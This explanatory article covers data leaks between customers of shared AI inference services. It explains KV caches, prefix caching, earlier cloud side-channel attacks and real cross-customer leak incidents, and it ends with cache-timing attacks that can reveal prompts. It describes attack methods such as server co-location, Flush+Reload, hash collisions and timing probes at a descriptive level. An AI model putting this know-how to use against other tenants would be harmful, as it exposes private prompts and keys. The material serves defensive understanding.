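# Isolation failures and timing leaks in shared AI inference services

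## What do customers share when they use the same AI service?

A hosted AI service runs a trained model on the provider's computers and answers customers' requests over the internet. Engineers call this work inference, to distinguish it from training. A hospital, a law firm and a student's homework app may all use the same service, and their requests may be in the memory of one graphics processor (GPU) at the same time.

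Customers share GPUs because it is cheaper. A customer can rent whole GPUs and keep everyone else off them, but GPUs are expensive and most customers cannot keep one busy. The alternative is to pay per token (a word or a piece of a word). *Powering the agents*, by Chen, Flansburg and colleagues, describes this tradeoff from the perspective of Cloudflare, a network company that also hosts models. Each request costs less because nobody pays for an entire GPU, but customers contend with other people's traffic. *A Year in LLM Serving*, by Nixon, Durbin and colleagues (2026), covers a year on one platform, which received 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users to 9,174 models. More than half of those models were private ones that customers had deployed for restricted use.

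A tenant is a customer whose data should stay separate from everyone else's on a shared AI service. *Tenant isolation*, an older guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes isolation as the mechanisms that block one tenant's access to another's resources, even when both run on the same infrastructure. An isolation failure is any event in which one tenant's data or control reaches another tenant or an outsider.

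### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

A language model answers in two phases. During prefill, it processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. During decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, each requiring a full pass through the model.

In every layer, the model computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for each token. To predict the next token, the model uses attention: it compares the newest query with the keys of all earlier tokens and averages their values, weighted by the resulting scores. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the answer grows, so the server stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them.

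It is big. The formula for one token is

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number

where the 2 stands for one key and one value, and a KV head is one of several parallel sets of keys and values within a layer. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, works the sum for Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta with 80 layers, 8 KV heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number. The result is 327,680 bytes, or about a third of a megabyte, for a token that may stand for four letters of text. A prompt of 128,000 tokens, roughly a long novel, needs 42 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU, has 80.

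Newer designs use less memory per token. In Qwen3.6-27B only 16 of the 64 layers keep a full cache, and *Minima-KV* (2026) gives the cache size as 65,536 bytes per token, a fifth of Llama's. But prompts have grown longer. Software agents resend their whole history at every step, along with the files they have opened and the output of their commands. *A Flat KV Cache Storage Architecture for LLM Serving* (2026) reports that the cache of a single agent session can reach tens of gigabytes. Memory for the KV cache is therefore scarce, and much of the sharing described below is meant to save it.

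The KV cache holds numbers rather than text, which offers limited protection because the model works from those numbers. A model that attends to another tenant's cache can write an answer based on that tenant's prompt.

### From the gateway to a machine

A request first reaches the gateway, a set of front-end servers that check the customer's access key, enforce usage limits and count tokens for billing. All customers share the same gateway, because running a separate one for each would multiply the cost without making the service faster.

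A router, also called a load balancer, picks the machine that will handle each request. Any idle machine with the right model could do it, but some can do it with less computation because of prefix caching. After a request finishes, the server can keep the request's KV cache for a while. If a later prompt begins with the same tokens, the server reuses the stored keys and values for those tokens and runs prefill only on the rest. The match has to start at the first token because a token's keys and values depend on everything before it, so the same sentence produces different keys and values when it follows different text.

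Caching saves a lot of computation. In *KVCache Cache in the Wild* (2025), Wang, Han and colleagues examined two workloads at Alibaba's cloud business. They calculated that, with unlimited storage, 62% of the cache blocks in the consumer chatbot workload and 54% in the business workload could come from earlier requests. For coding agents, *TraceLab* (2026) reports that about 96% of prompt tokens came from the cache. Providers pass part of the savings on to customers. OpenAI discounts cached input by up to 95%. In an example from its documentation, ten requests with the same opening cost 2.15 times the price of processing that opening once, compared with ten times without caching.

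The router has two conflicting aims: to spread the load and to send each request to a machine that already holds the right cache. On the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied, the router picks the few least busy machines and then chooses the one with the most reusable cache. OpenAI routes by current load and by a hash, a short fingerprint, of the prompt's first tokens. Cloudflare asks customers to label the requests that belong to one session. Chen, Flansburg and Krasnov report in *Building the foundation for running extra-large language models* that when Cloudflare's heaviest internal users began adding these labels, the share of input tokens served from cache at peak times rose from 60% to 80%.

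Customers share the machines that hold these caches. The operator decides whether they also share the entries, and can keep them separate by adding a customer-specific value to the key under which each entry is stored. OpenAI does not share caches across organisations. This may sacrifice little reuse, since Wang and colleagues found that nearly all reuse came from a user's own earlier requests. Hits between users were rare, apparently because customers write their own standing instructions. However, the records in that study date from December 2024 and February 2025. Users of a popular coding agent all send the same long opening instructions, so customers' requests may well overlap more now.

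Reuse also measurably shortens the wait for a response. The time to first token, the delay between sending a prompt and receiving the first piece of the answer, grows mainly with the length of the prompt. Nixon and colleagues found shorter delays for cached prompts than for uncached ones of similar length. The difference was largest for long prompts and small for short ones.

### In the batch

On the chosen machine, a scheduler decides which requests run next and combines them into a batch, a group that goes through the model together. Batching provides most of the cost savings because the GPU must read the model's weights from memory to produce a token, and one reading can serve every request in the batch. By Singh's calculation, an H100 in the decode phase with only one request uses about 1/295 of its arithmetic capacity and waits for memory the rest of the time.

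Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* gives figures for a real deployment of the open model Kimi K2.6. A single request running alone received 125 tokens per second. With 64 requests at once, the same system produced 2,192 tokens per second in total, more than seventeen times as many. Each request received only about 34 tokens per second, so every customer waited longer.

After each step, finished requests leave the batch and waiting ones join, so a tenant's neighbours can change many times during one answer. In the standard design, which Kwon, Li and colleagues (2023) set out in *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention*, sharing a batch does not mix the texts of different requests. Almost every calculation treats each token separately. The exception is attention, which reads the keys and values of other tokens and must read only those of the same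 request.

A table keeps each request to the right parts of the cache memory. Older systems reserved one unbroken stretch of memory per request, long enough for the longest possible answer, and Kwon and colleagues found that only 20% to 38% of that memory held anything useful. Their system, vLLM, uses a method from operating systems. It divides cache memory into small blocks, or pages, typically of 16 tokens each, and assigns them as needed. A request's pages can be anywhere in that memory, and a block table records where. In their worked example, a seven-token prompt occupies physical blocks 7 and 1, and when the answer outgrows these, the next tokens go into block 3. Another customer's request can be assigned the blocks in between. This wastes much less memory, so more requests fit on the GPU, and throughput was two to four times that of the best earlier systems.

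When a request ends, its pages return to the common pool for anyone's next request. Inference engines usually do not wipe them first. *GLM-5.3 auf Workers AI gab Fremddaten aus* (2026), a report in the German trade publication KIberblick, says that the engines overwrite old pages instead, for speed. Until then, a free page still contains the previous tenant's keys and values.

The separation between two tenants on a GPU depends largely on correct bookkeeping. Cloudflare notes that hundreds of requests read and write pages of the same physical cache, and that at its volumes a one-in-a-billion mistake would occur regularly. On the platform that handles 6.12 billion requests a year, one error per billion requests would mean about six errors a year.

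### Two pools of machines

When prefill and decode run on the same GPU, a long prompt from one customer makes other customers' answers stutter. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) gives this interference as the reason for separating the two phases. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic. *DistServe* (2024), an early proposal for the separation, reports that a single 512-token prompt to a 13-billion-parameter model can fully occupy an A100, the GPU generation before the H100. Decode needs little arithmetic and mostly waits for memory.

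Many large services now run prefill and decode on separate pools of machines. *Not All Prefills Are Equal* (2026) calls this the industry standard and names DeepSeek and Google's Gemini among its users. At Cloudflare, according to Chen and colleagues, the router sends each request first to a prefill server, which fills the KV cache, and then to a decode server with instructions for fetching that cache. After Cloudflare separated the two stages, the 90th-percentile time per token, a measure of the slow cases, fell from about 100 milliseconds to between 20 and 30. The operator can also size and tune each pool for its own job, which saves hardware.

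The cache has to be sent from one set of machines to the other. For a 100,000-token prompt to the open model MiniMax-M2.5, the cache is about 27 gigabytes, which Nixon and colleagues estimate would take 2.7 seconds to send over a 10-gigabyte-per-second link. Tenants now share both sets of machines and the network between them, and the records at both ends have to match. Some operators share caches more widely. Cloudflare's software can let every machine in a cluster reuse a cache computed by any other, and can move older entries from GPU memory to solid-state drives, where they last longer.

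### The reply and the log

Most chat services stream the answer in small pieces as decode produces them, so the customer can start reading right away. The pieces travel through the same routers and gateways as other customers' answers. Encryption hides the words in transit, but not when each piece is sent or, unless the service adds padding, roughly how large it is.

The provider also keeps records of requests for billing, finding faults and detecting abuse. One logging system for all tenants is cheaper to run and search than thousands of separate ones. Some logs contain the full text, but the one that Nixon and colleagues released lists only the user (under an anonymous identifier), the model, the machine, the times and the token counts for each request, with no prompts.

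### Who might learn something

Another customer with an ordinary account, sending ordinary requests, shares the batch, the cache memory and often the GPU with the victim. However, that customer sees only the replies to their own requests and how long those replies took.

A network observer, such as an internet provider, an employer or someone on the same Wi-Fi, does not interact with the service but can see the encrypted packets and their sizes and timings.

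The host normally handles prompts in readable form, and so do many intermediaries, such as model routers, which are businesses that forward requests to one of several hosts (not the load balancers inside a host). They can read a prompt without breaking into anything, so the privacy risk depends on which copies they keep and who can access them. It is an isolation failure if a copy reaches another tenant or an outsider.

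An attacker may also be an outsider with no account and no special position on the network, who finds a model server or database that someone left reachable without a password. The outsider gets access to whatever that system exposes, which may include control of the machine.

These parties obtain either content or clues about content. Content means the prompt, the answer, an uploaded file, or a KV cache that a model can use. A clue might be the length of an answer, its likely topic, or the fact that someone recently sent a prompt with a certain opening. Clues typically come through a side channel, which is something observable other than the output. The *side channel* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, gives execution time and memory as examples.

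Leaks of content usually result from a mistake, such as a bug, a wrong setting or a copy in the wrong place, which the operator can correct once it is found. Clues such as response times are harder to get rid of, because many of them come from a system that is working as intended. Prefix caching makes some replies start sooner, and a customer can detect this by timing them. To hide the difference, the operator has to give up some of the speed or let customers share less of the system.

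## What did attacks on shared cloud computers show before AI services?

Cloud companies rented out shares of the same computer long before they hosted language models. They split a physical server into virtual machines, each of which looks like a separate computer to its customer. A program called the hypervisor gives each virtual machine its own region of memory and blocks access to the rest. But the virtual machines still compete for the same processor, so a customer can learn something about the others on the server by timing its own programs.

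Ristenpart, Tromer and colleagues (2009), in *Hey, You, Get Off of My Cloud*, tested how far an ordinary customer could get in attacking another customer on EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual machines. The attacker has to get a virtual machine onto the victim's server, confirm that it is there, and extract information.

### Getting onto the same server

Amazon did not publish how it assigned virtual machines to servers, but Ristenpart and colleagues noticed that machines launched at about the same time often ended up on the same server. They launched a victim machine from one account and, within five minutes, 20 attacking machines from another. In 12 of 30 trials, an attacking machine landed on the victim's server. A round of 20 small virtual machines cost about two dollars, at ten cents an hour each. Waiting two days before launching the attackers did not lower the odds. An attacker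 might also control when the victim launches by sending traffic to a website, since many websites launch extra copies of themselves when traffic rises.

Without that timing, the attack took more effort. Over 18 days, the researchers launched 1,785 virtual machines, trying to share physical computers with 1,686 web servers that belonged to other customers. They succeeded with 141 of the servers, or 8.4%.

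Confirming that two virtual machines shared an EC2 server was easy. All the virtual machines on a server sent their traffic through the same management machine, and a standard network tool revealed its address, so two virtual machines with the same management address were on the same server. Packets between virtual machines on the same server also had a median round trip of 0.24 milliseconds, compared with 0.44 to 1.19 milliseconds to machines elsewhere in the cloud. To check the method, the researchers had one virtual machine send five-bit messages to another through the shared hard disk. The sender read heavily from the disk to signal a one and stayed idle to signal a zero, and the receiver detected the difference by timing its own reads. Of 62 messages, 60 arrived without error.

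The information the researchers extracted was modest. On EC2, they could estimate how much traffic a neighbour's website received. On a similar machine in their laboratory, they detected 95% of the keystrokes in a remote session and timed them to within about 13 milliseconds, which is precise enough to help guess a password from its typing rhythm. They did not recover any encryption keys.

### How a processor cache leaks a key

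Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, which is unrelated to the KV cache. In *FLUSH+RELOAD*, Yarom and Falkner (2014) found that reading cached data took about 44 clock cycles on one test machine, while fetching it from main memory nearly always took 270 to 290. A program cannot look up what is in the cache, but it can tell whether a particular item is there by timing how long the item takes to read.

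Their attack needs a piece of memory that the spy and victim share, typically the code of a program they both use. The spy flushes that piece from the cache, waits briefly, then times how long it takes to reload. If the reload is fast, the victim has used that code in the meantime.

Yarom and Falkner used this attack on GnuPG, a widely used encryption program. Its decryption routine went through the private key bit by bit, squaring a number for every bit and then also multiplying if the bit was 1. The spy program detected when the code for each operation ran and worked out the key from the order. With spy and victim in separate virtual machines, a single signature or decryption revealed 96.7% of the key's bits on average, and they concluded that two signatures were enough to recover the whole key. However, nothing else was running on their laboratory machines, and they expected more errors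 on a busy server.

Hypervisors used deduplication to fit more virtual machines onto a server, which meant two customers could share memory. The hypervisor looks for identical memory pages, 4 kilobytes each, and keeps one shared copy. If a customer writes to a shared page, the hypervisor first makes that customer a private copy.

Making the copy takes time, and *Memory Deduplication as a Threat to the Guest OS* (Suzaki, Iijima and colleagues, 2011) showed that this delay also leaks information. The attacker loaded a copy of a program into its own memory, waited five minutes for the hypervisor to merge any duplicates, and then wrote one byte to each page. For sshd, a program that accepts remote logins, the average write took 0.45 microseconds when the neighbour was not running sshd and 7.50 microseconds when it was. The attacker could also tell that a neighbour's browser had downloaded the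 Google logo, which encryption hides from anyone watching the network.

In this attack, the attacker must already know the content and can only test whether someone else has it too. If there are several neighbours, the test does not show which one has it. The method also gave unstable results for small programs such as Internet Explorer 6, which filled only 22 pages, most of them already in memory before it started.

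Turning off deduplication stops both of these attacks, but others don't need shared memory. In the older Prime+Probe method, the attacker fills part of the cache with its own data, waits, and times how long it takes to read that data back. Slow reads mean the victim has pushed some of it out. *Cross-VM Side Channels and Their Use to Extract Private Keys* (Zhang, Juels and colleagues, 2012) used this method in the first demonstration of taking a key from another virtual machine.

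The attack was hard because the attacker had to run on the same processor core as the victim and check the cache many times during one calculation. The hypervisor normally switched between virtual machines every 30 milliseconds, which allowed fewer than ten checks during a 200-millisecond decryption step. Zhang and colleagues used a second virtual processor to send a stream of interrupts, each of which woke the attacker's program so it could check the cache again. They then used statistical models to clean up the measurements and joined fragments from many decryptions. After a few hours of observation, again in a laboratory, fewer than 10,000 candidate keys remained, few enough for a computer to try quickly.

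### Do the attacks still work?

Clouds have become harder to attack since then. Private virtual networks hide the addresses that revealed a shared server in 2009, and data centres are much larger. Many customers now rent short-lived containers, small packages of software that the provider starts and stops on demand, and they cannot choose where these run.

Zhao, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Everywhere All at Once*, found a way to run their containers on the same servers as a victim's on one such service, Google's Cloud Run. They told servers apart by boot time, which they calculated from a processor counter that starts at zero when the machine boots. They also found that Cloud Run spreads a service over many servers when demand for it jumps, so they created sudden demand for their own. They occupied 904 servers at once, at an estimated cost of 23 dollars, in a data centre where they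 had counted at least 1,702. Across three data centres they shared servers with between 61% and 100% of a victim's containers, and always with at least one. Google classed this as an abuse risk and passed it to its Trust & Safety team.

An attacker on a shared machine has to pick out one victim's activity from that of many other tenants. Amazon's security documentation had dismissed attacks on the last-level cache, which all of a processor's cores share, as impractical. Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2024), in *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud*, carried one out on Cloud Run. Existing methods took 10 to 24 times as long there as on a quiet machine. With those methods, preparing to watch every part of the cache would have taken at least 14.6 hours, longer than most containers last, but the team's improved method took 2.4 minutes.

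They tested the attack on 52 victims of their own and detected a signal in 47. Each victim was creating digital signatures, and every signature depends on a one-time secret number. The attack recovered a median of 81% of that number's bits and took 19 seconds on average, not counting the time to get onto the server. Enough of these bits can reveal the signing key. The victims ran signing code with a known weakness, so the result does not mean that any key on Cloud Run could be stolen this quickly. But it does show that the attack can work despite the noise of a live cloud. *From Colocation to Exfiltration* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) reports that cloud companies were still sceptical a year later.

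### What the providers did, and what it cost

Cloud providers no longer deduplicate memory across customers, which rules out Flush+Reload between them. As a result, providers store many copies of the same operating system files and fit fewer virtual machines onto each server. Software authors also changed their code. GnuPG now multiplies for every bit of the key and discards the result when the bit is 0, so the order of operations no longer matches the key. The extra computation is acceptable in a short cryptographic routine, but Yarom and Falkner considered it unreasonable for ordinary software, where secrets can also affect which code runs.

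Providers also keep two tenants from using the same core at the same time. Many processor cores run two threads at once, and both use the core's innermost cache, L1. Turning off the second thread would prevent leaks between the two but reduce performance a lot. Core scheduling reduces it less by keeping both threads on and letting virtual machines share a core only if they are trusted not to attack each other. A thread may therefore sit idle while other customers have work waiting. The hypervisor also empties L1 before a virtual machine resumes, and that machine then has to fetch its data from slower memory again.

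These measures became urgent in 2018 because of flaws in how processors run instructions early. A processor often carries out an instruction before it knows whether the instruction is allowed. It cancels the result if necessary, but traces remain in the cache. One such flaw, L1TF, lets a virtual machine on an older Intel processor read anything in its core's L1 cache, including other tenants' data. A complete fix requires newer processors or giving up a hardware feature that virtual machines need for speed. Providers instead tried to keep other tenants' data out of L1 whenever an attacker could read it.

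*Rain* (Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues, 2025) showed that a customer's virtual machine can still steal data when it runs on one thread of a core while the hypervisor runs on the other. Preventing this would mean stopping the customer's thread whenever the hypervisor runs, which would greatly reduce speed, and Linux developers had doubted that anyone could exploit the gap. The researchers tricked the hypervisor into loading memory they chose into L1 ahead of time, then read it from the other thread. On Google Cloud, they took a web server's private encryption key from another virtual machine in 15 hours on average. The attack, which they named L1TF Reloaded, also revealed which other customers were on the server and what programs they ran, according to VUSec, the group behind the work.

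The same attack on Amazon's cloud yielded only harmless data about the host, because Amazon's hypervisor keeps customers' memory out of its own reach. Google has since added a similar protection and paid the researchers more than $150,000. The researchers had rented whole servers to avoid accessing other customers' data, but both companies confirmed that their shared servers use the same hardware and software.

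VMScape, which researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in September 2025, attacks the branch predictor, the part of a processor that guesses which instructions come next. The predictor on AMD's Zen processors does not distinguish a customer's virtual machine from the host, according to the researchers' summary on Openwall (2025). A malicious customer can therefore train it to make wrong guesses in QEMU, a host program that supports virtual machines, and read QEMU's memory. The attack read 32 bytes per second, according to the abstract in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection (Spectre-BTI) Attack Primitives on CPUs* (2025). Reading a gigabyte at that rate would take about a year, but reading a 32-byte encryption key takes one second once the attacker has found it. Linux now clears the predictor before control passes from a virtual machine to a program like QEMU. Red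 Hat's *CVE-2025-40300* warns that this slows workloads that often switch between the two.

Customers who do not want to rely on such fixes can rent a dedicated host, a server that no other customer uses. Ristenpart and colleagues recommended this in 2009 because nobody could be sure of having found every side channel. The customer pays for any part of the server that stands idle. With good packing, this extra cost should never exceed the cost of one machine for each type of virtual machine, which is a large sum for a customer who needs only an eighth of a server, though a small one for a bank. The customer also has to trust the provider to keep others off the server. *HomeAlone*, by Zhang, Juels and colleagues, used side channels to check whether the provider had done so, by looking for signs of an unexpected neighbour.

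### What carries over to AI services

An attacker on a shared AI service can skip the placement step, because all customers call the same endpoint and the router often sends prompts with the same opening to the same machine. The attacker does not need 20 virtual machines or a way to recognise the server.

Prefix caching resembles memory deduplication because in both, a shared copy changes how long an operation takes. If the provider lets tenants share cache entries, someone who can guess the content may be able to test whether another tenant has used it, as in Suzaki and colleagues' attack. Separating cache entries by customer is equivalent to turning deduplication off.

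But a customer who can only send prompts and see replies arrive over a network has much less control than one who rents a virtual machine. The attackers described above ran their own programs on the victim's server, where they could flush chosen memory and count processor cycles. No one could pick out a single processor-cache hit from across the internet, because the delay that Yarom and Falkner measured lasts less than a tenth of a microsecond, while even two virtual machines on the same EC2 server needed 240 microseconds to exchange packets.

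Skipping prefill saves far more time. A 70-billion-parameter model needs roughly 140 trillion arithmetic operations to process a thousand prompt tokens, which takes a single H100 at least a seventh of a second. Dividing the work among several GPUs still leaves tens of milliseconds. A delay that long can be detectable over an ordinary connection, although queues and other customers' requests also affect response times.

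The older attacks still matter for AI services because these services hold prompts as ordinary text in the memory of conventional computers before sending them to a GPU. If the operator rents virtual machines on shared hosts, a flaw like the one behind L1TF Reloaded could expose those prompts to another customer of the same cloud, even one who has never used the AI service.

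## How can one customer receive another customer's text?

A bug can send one customer's text to another even when no one is attacking the service. Between 27 August and 9 September 2026, 155 replies from the open model GLM-5.3 on Workers AI, Cloudflare's model-hosting service, contained data from other customers' requests. Cloudflare explained on 26 October in *Cross-request KV cache exposure in the GLM-5.3 Workers AI model* (2026) that a configuration mistake had triggered a bug in SGLang, an open-source inference engine similar to vLLM.

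### A rejected prompt that ran anyway

Cloudflare offered GLM-5.3 with a context window (the most text a model can take into account at once) of 1,048,576 tokens. But the KV cache on the prefill machines had room for only 681,280 tokens, or 65% of that. KIberblick reports that Cloudflare knew about the gap before launch and expected SGLang to refuse longer prompts with an error.

SGLang did reject them, but the rejected requests kept going. KIberblick and Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026) describe the sequence:

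1. A customer sends a prompt of, say, 700,000 tokens.
2. SGLang marks the request as rejected and replaces the prompt with a placeholder of one token.
3. A later check tests whether the request has finished, but not whether SGLang rejected it, so the request continues.
4. The prefill machine processes the placeholder and fills a single page of KV cache.
5. The decode machine reads every page it has reserved for the request. All but one still hold keys and values from earlier requests, because nothing has overwritten them.
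6. The model writes a fluent answer from that material, and the customer receives it with HTTP status 200, the web's code for success.

If each page held 16 tokens, as is typical in vLLM, a 700,000-token prompt would need 43,750 pages, and prefill would have filled only one.

The leaked data came from requests that other customers had sent to the same model shortly before. Those customers' prompts did not need to be long, and they saw nothing unusual. A reply could also draw on pages from several of them, so we can't work out from the figure of 155 how many people's text leaked. Cloudflare found no evidence of deliberate exploitation, and the requests that triggered the bug looked like normal work with very long inputs.

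Cloudflare's tests before launch missed the problem because they covered status codes, streaming and speed, but not whether the answers were correct. Another SGLang user had reported the same bug on 6 July, seven weeks before the launch, but described it as garbage output. The bug is easy to mistake for that on a test server with one user, because the leftover pages contain only that user's own earlier text.

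Gadi Evron of the security company Knostic reported the leak to Cloudflare on 8 September. Cloudflare reproduced it the next day, within 25 minutes of declaring an incident. It withdrew the model from public use at 14:00 UTC and restored it at 19:40. The prefill cache now holds about 2.04 million tokens, roughly twice the context window. SGLang rejects over-long prompts before any data moves between machines, and Cloudflare compares the cache size with the context window before each deployment.

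At the time, Cloudflare reported only "increased errors" in Workers AI on its status page. IsDown's *Cloudflare Workers AI increased errors* (2026), a copy of the notice on an outage-tracking site, labels the incident minor. Cloudflare published a full account almost seven weeks later, a week after SGLang released a version with fixes. According to KIberblick and Digital Matters, Cloudflare did not say in that account whether it had contacted the affected customers.

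### Data that arrives too late

The SGLang team published its own post, *SGLang security update: improving request isolation*, on the same day. KIberblick's summary describes related bugs that do not depend on long prompts.

These failures arise when the KV cache is transferred between the two pools of machines. The prefill machine writes the cache directly into the decode machine's memory using remote direct memory access (RDMA), which bypasses the decode machine's processor. If a customer cancels a request during the transfer, the decode machine can reassign the request's memory pages to another customer before the rest of the cache arrives. The late data then overwrites part of the second customer's cache, and the model continues the second customer's answer from the first customer's text.

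A use-after-free is a bug in which a program keeps using memory it has already freed. The SGLang team calls its version a "distributed use-after-free" because one machine frees the memory and another keeps writing to it. SGLang's default settings had allowed this since early 2025. Cancelled requests are common, since closing a browser tab can cause one, but data reaches another request only if the freed pages are reassigned to it before the last data arrives.

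These bugs affect only installations that run prefill and decode on separate servers and transfer the cache between them with Mooncake, NIXL or MORI. Version 0.5.21 protects Mooncake and NIXL installations by default. MORI installations need 0.5.22, and a few fixes came only in 0.5.23. Older release lines get no fixes.

SGLang also has an optional checksum, a short number calculated from the cached data. The decode machine compares the checksum of the cache it received with the checksum of the cache the prefill machine sent. If they differ, the data changed on the way. The option is off by default because it takes computing time, and it does not yet work with every type of model.

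Many services run the same code, so a fault in it can affect many customers. *Announcing SGLang v1.0* (LMSYS, 2026) reports that SGLang runs on hundreds of thousands of GPUs. Before that release, on 4 December, SGLang sometimes changed or ignored settings it could not apply and kept running with a warning. LMSYS, the organisation behind SGLang, now treats any silent override of a user's explicit setting as a bug. In the cases fixed so far, the server refuses to start or rejects the request with an error. Operators would probably prefer this to a server that accepts prompts it has no room for, even if more launches fail.

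### ChatGPT's mixed-up users

In March 2023, a bug outside the language model caused ChatGPT to show some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the bug to redis-py, an open-source library that connected the company's servers to Redis, a fast store for frequently needed user data.

The servers kept a pool of open connections to Redis and reused them for different users. On each connection, requests went into one queue and responses came out of another. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the response, the response stayed in the connection, and the next request could receive it, even if it came from a different user.

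At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI made a change that caused a spike in canceled requests. Most of the resulting mix-ups caused an error because the leftover data was the wrong type, but when the type matched, the server accepted another user's data as valid. A KV cache lacks this protection because all its pages have the same format and the model can compute with any of them.

Besides chat titles, the bug may have revealed the first message of a new conversation and the payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. These details included names, email and payment addresses, card types, expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers. OpenAI believed that extremely few people had their details seen by someone else. A subscriber could see another subscriber's details only by opening a misdirected confirmation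 email or visiting the subscription management page during those hours.

OpenAI took ChatGPT offline, fixed the library with its maintainers and notified the affected users. It also added a check that data from Redis belongs to the user who requested it. That check takes little time for a small user record, but a similar check would slow the service more for a KV cache, which is far larger.

### Two prompts with the same cache key

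Prefix caching can mix up prompts even when no request is cancelled. The engine finds reusable entries by comparing short hashes of the text, not the text itself. If two different texts have the same hash (a collision), the engine reuses keys and values computed from the wrong text.

vLLM used Python's built-in hash function, which is fast but offers no protection against someone who looks for collisions on purpose. From Python 3.12 onwards, one of its inputs, the hash of an empty value called None, became a fixed number that anyone can know in advance. NVD's *CVE-2025-25183*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, warns that this made deliberate collisions more feasible. An attacker who knew a prompt in use could construct another with the same hash and send it first. The victim's answer would then rest on the attacker's text.

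Two entries should almost never have the same hash by accident. Python's hashes are 64-bit numbers on ordinary servers. If they are evenly spread, the chance that any two of *n* entries collide is about *n*² / 2⁶⁵, or one in 37 million for a million entries.

OSV's *CVE-2025-25183* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 2.6 out of 10, with no effect on confidentiality and a small effect on the integrity of answers. The rating seems reasonable, because an attacker must already know the victim's prompt to build the collision and so has little left to learn. vLLM fixed the problem in version 0.7.2.

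Cache keys can still leave out too much. VulDB's *Submit #831438*, a bug report about SGLang 0.5.11, concerns the cache that keeps the engine from processing the same image twice. According to the report, the key omits the shape of the image data, so a wide image and a tall one with the same bytes could share an entry. The key also omits the tenant, so customers can share entries and may be able to detect each other's images by timing. Semantic caches, which match questions by meaning, use an even looser test for whether two requests are the same.

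### What happened to Claude on 5 June 2026?

Several of Anthropic's Claude models failed for more than three hours that day, and some users said they had received other people's answers. *突发！Claude大面积宕机，用户竟收到“别人的对话”* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, collected their accounts. One screenshot showed Claude working on a stranger's task, an article about Colombian sport, in a user's window. Chubby, a well-known poster on X, received an API reply unrelated to the prompt and, after repeated checks, blamed the service rather than the calling code. The security company cside wrote that it had seen screenshots and first-hand reports. It did not publish the images because they contained what appeared to be other customers' prompts and outputs.

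新智元 presented the leak as suspected. Anthropic's status report instead described elevated errors from 15:08 UTC and full recovery by 18:27. VPN Central's *Anthropic Says Claude Model Errors Were Resolved After June 5 Service Disruption* notes that the report did not mention exposed customer data or a breach, and that Anthropic did not issue it as a security advisory. IBTimes Australia's *Claude AI Down?* also covered the event as an outage.

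Several independent complaints on the same day deserve to be taken seriously, especially as they came during a failure, when servers cancel and retry many requests. But a screenshot of an unrelated answer cannot establish where the text came from. The status report does not settle the matter either, because status reports can omit leaks. Three months later, Cloudflare's status page mentioned only increased errors on a day when its engineers had already reproduced a leak. It is therefore unclear from the June accounts whether any customer's data reached another customer.

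### Leak, hallucination or lost prompt?

A customer who gets an unrelated answer sees only that answer. It may contain someone else's text, or the model may have made it up (a hallucination). The service may also have lost the prompt before it reached the model. A chat model that receives an empty prompt can invent a task and carry it out, with plausible names and details. It could easily write an article about Colombian sport this way.

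Real names and addresses in a response do not prove a leak, because models sometimes repeat personal details from their training data. The evidence is much stronger if the text was never public and its owner confirms sending it to the service shortly before the response appeared. But the recipient can rarely find the owner, and posting the text online to look for them would spread it further.

Many services report how many input tokens they processed, so the customer can check this count without help. A count far below what the customer sent suggests that the prompt was lost or shortened.

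Sometimes an answer looks suspicious only because it differs from the previous answer to the same prompt. GCVE's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) records a claim that vLLM, up to version 0.19.0, read parts of the KV cache before anything had written to them. The entry is now marked as disputed. A third party explained that vLLM groups requests differently depending on when they arrive, which changes the order of the calculations and so the rounding. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer then changes too. The proposed patch did not stop the odd outputs, which fits this explanation but could also mean that the patch was wrong. vLLM has a setting that keeps results the same however it groups requests. If the answers still vary with that setting on, rounding is a less likely cause.

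The provider is in a much better position to find out. It can log which cache pages each request held and when, and which of those pages prefill had filled. If a page passed from one request to another and the second request read it before anything new was written there, data crossed between requests, regardless of what the answer looked like. The log also identifies the page's previous holder, and it doesn't need to contain any prompts.

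However, the provider can confirm that particular words leaked only by comparing the answer with the earlier prompts. Under zero data retention, a contract term that forbids storing prompts and outputs after answering, those prompts are normally gone. Customers who insist on that term for privacy may never learn for certain whether their text reached someone else. The provider can still use the log to narrow the search. Every affected prompt on GLM-5.3 was longer than 681,280 tokens, so token counts alone would be enough to identify the suspect requests.

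Operators can also test for leaks with canary text, a random string found nowhere else. One test account sends prompts containing the string, and the operator searches for it in the replies to another account. Twenty random lower-case letters allow about 2 × 10²⁸ combinations, so a model will not produce the right one by chance. A match is close to proof of a leak, but finding no match is weaker evidence that nothing leaked, because a model can draw on leaked text without quoting it. The test also has to recreate the conditions that trigger the bug. On GLM-5.3, canaries in prompts of ordinary length would have revealed nothing unless another test prompt exceeded the prefill cache. A tester would have to cancel requests mid-transfer to find SGLang's late writes.

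## Can response speed reveal another customer's prompt?

A service can leak information about a prompt even when every answer goes to the right customer. If customers share a prefix cache, one of them can send a guess at another's prompt and measure how long the reply takes to start. A short delay suggests that the server skipped part of prefill because someone else had recently sent the same text.

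The time saved by caching is easy to measure for long prompts. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, ran a 7-billion-parameter model on an A100 and read the times from the server's counters. The first token took 149.6 milliseconds when a 2,119-token opening was not in the cache and 32.8 milliseconds when it was. For a 1,447-token opening, the times were 104.1 and 38.7 milliseconds.

### What counts as a match?

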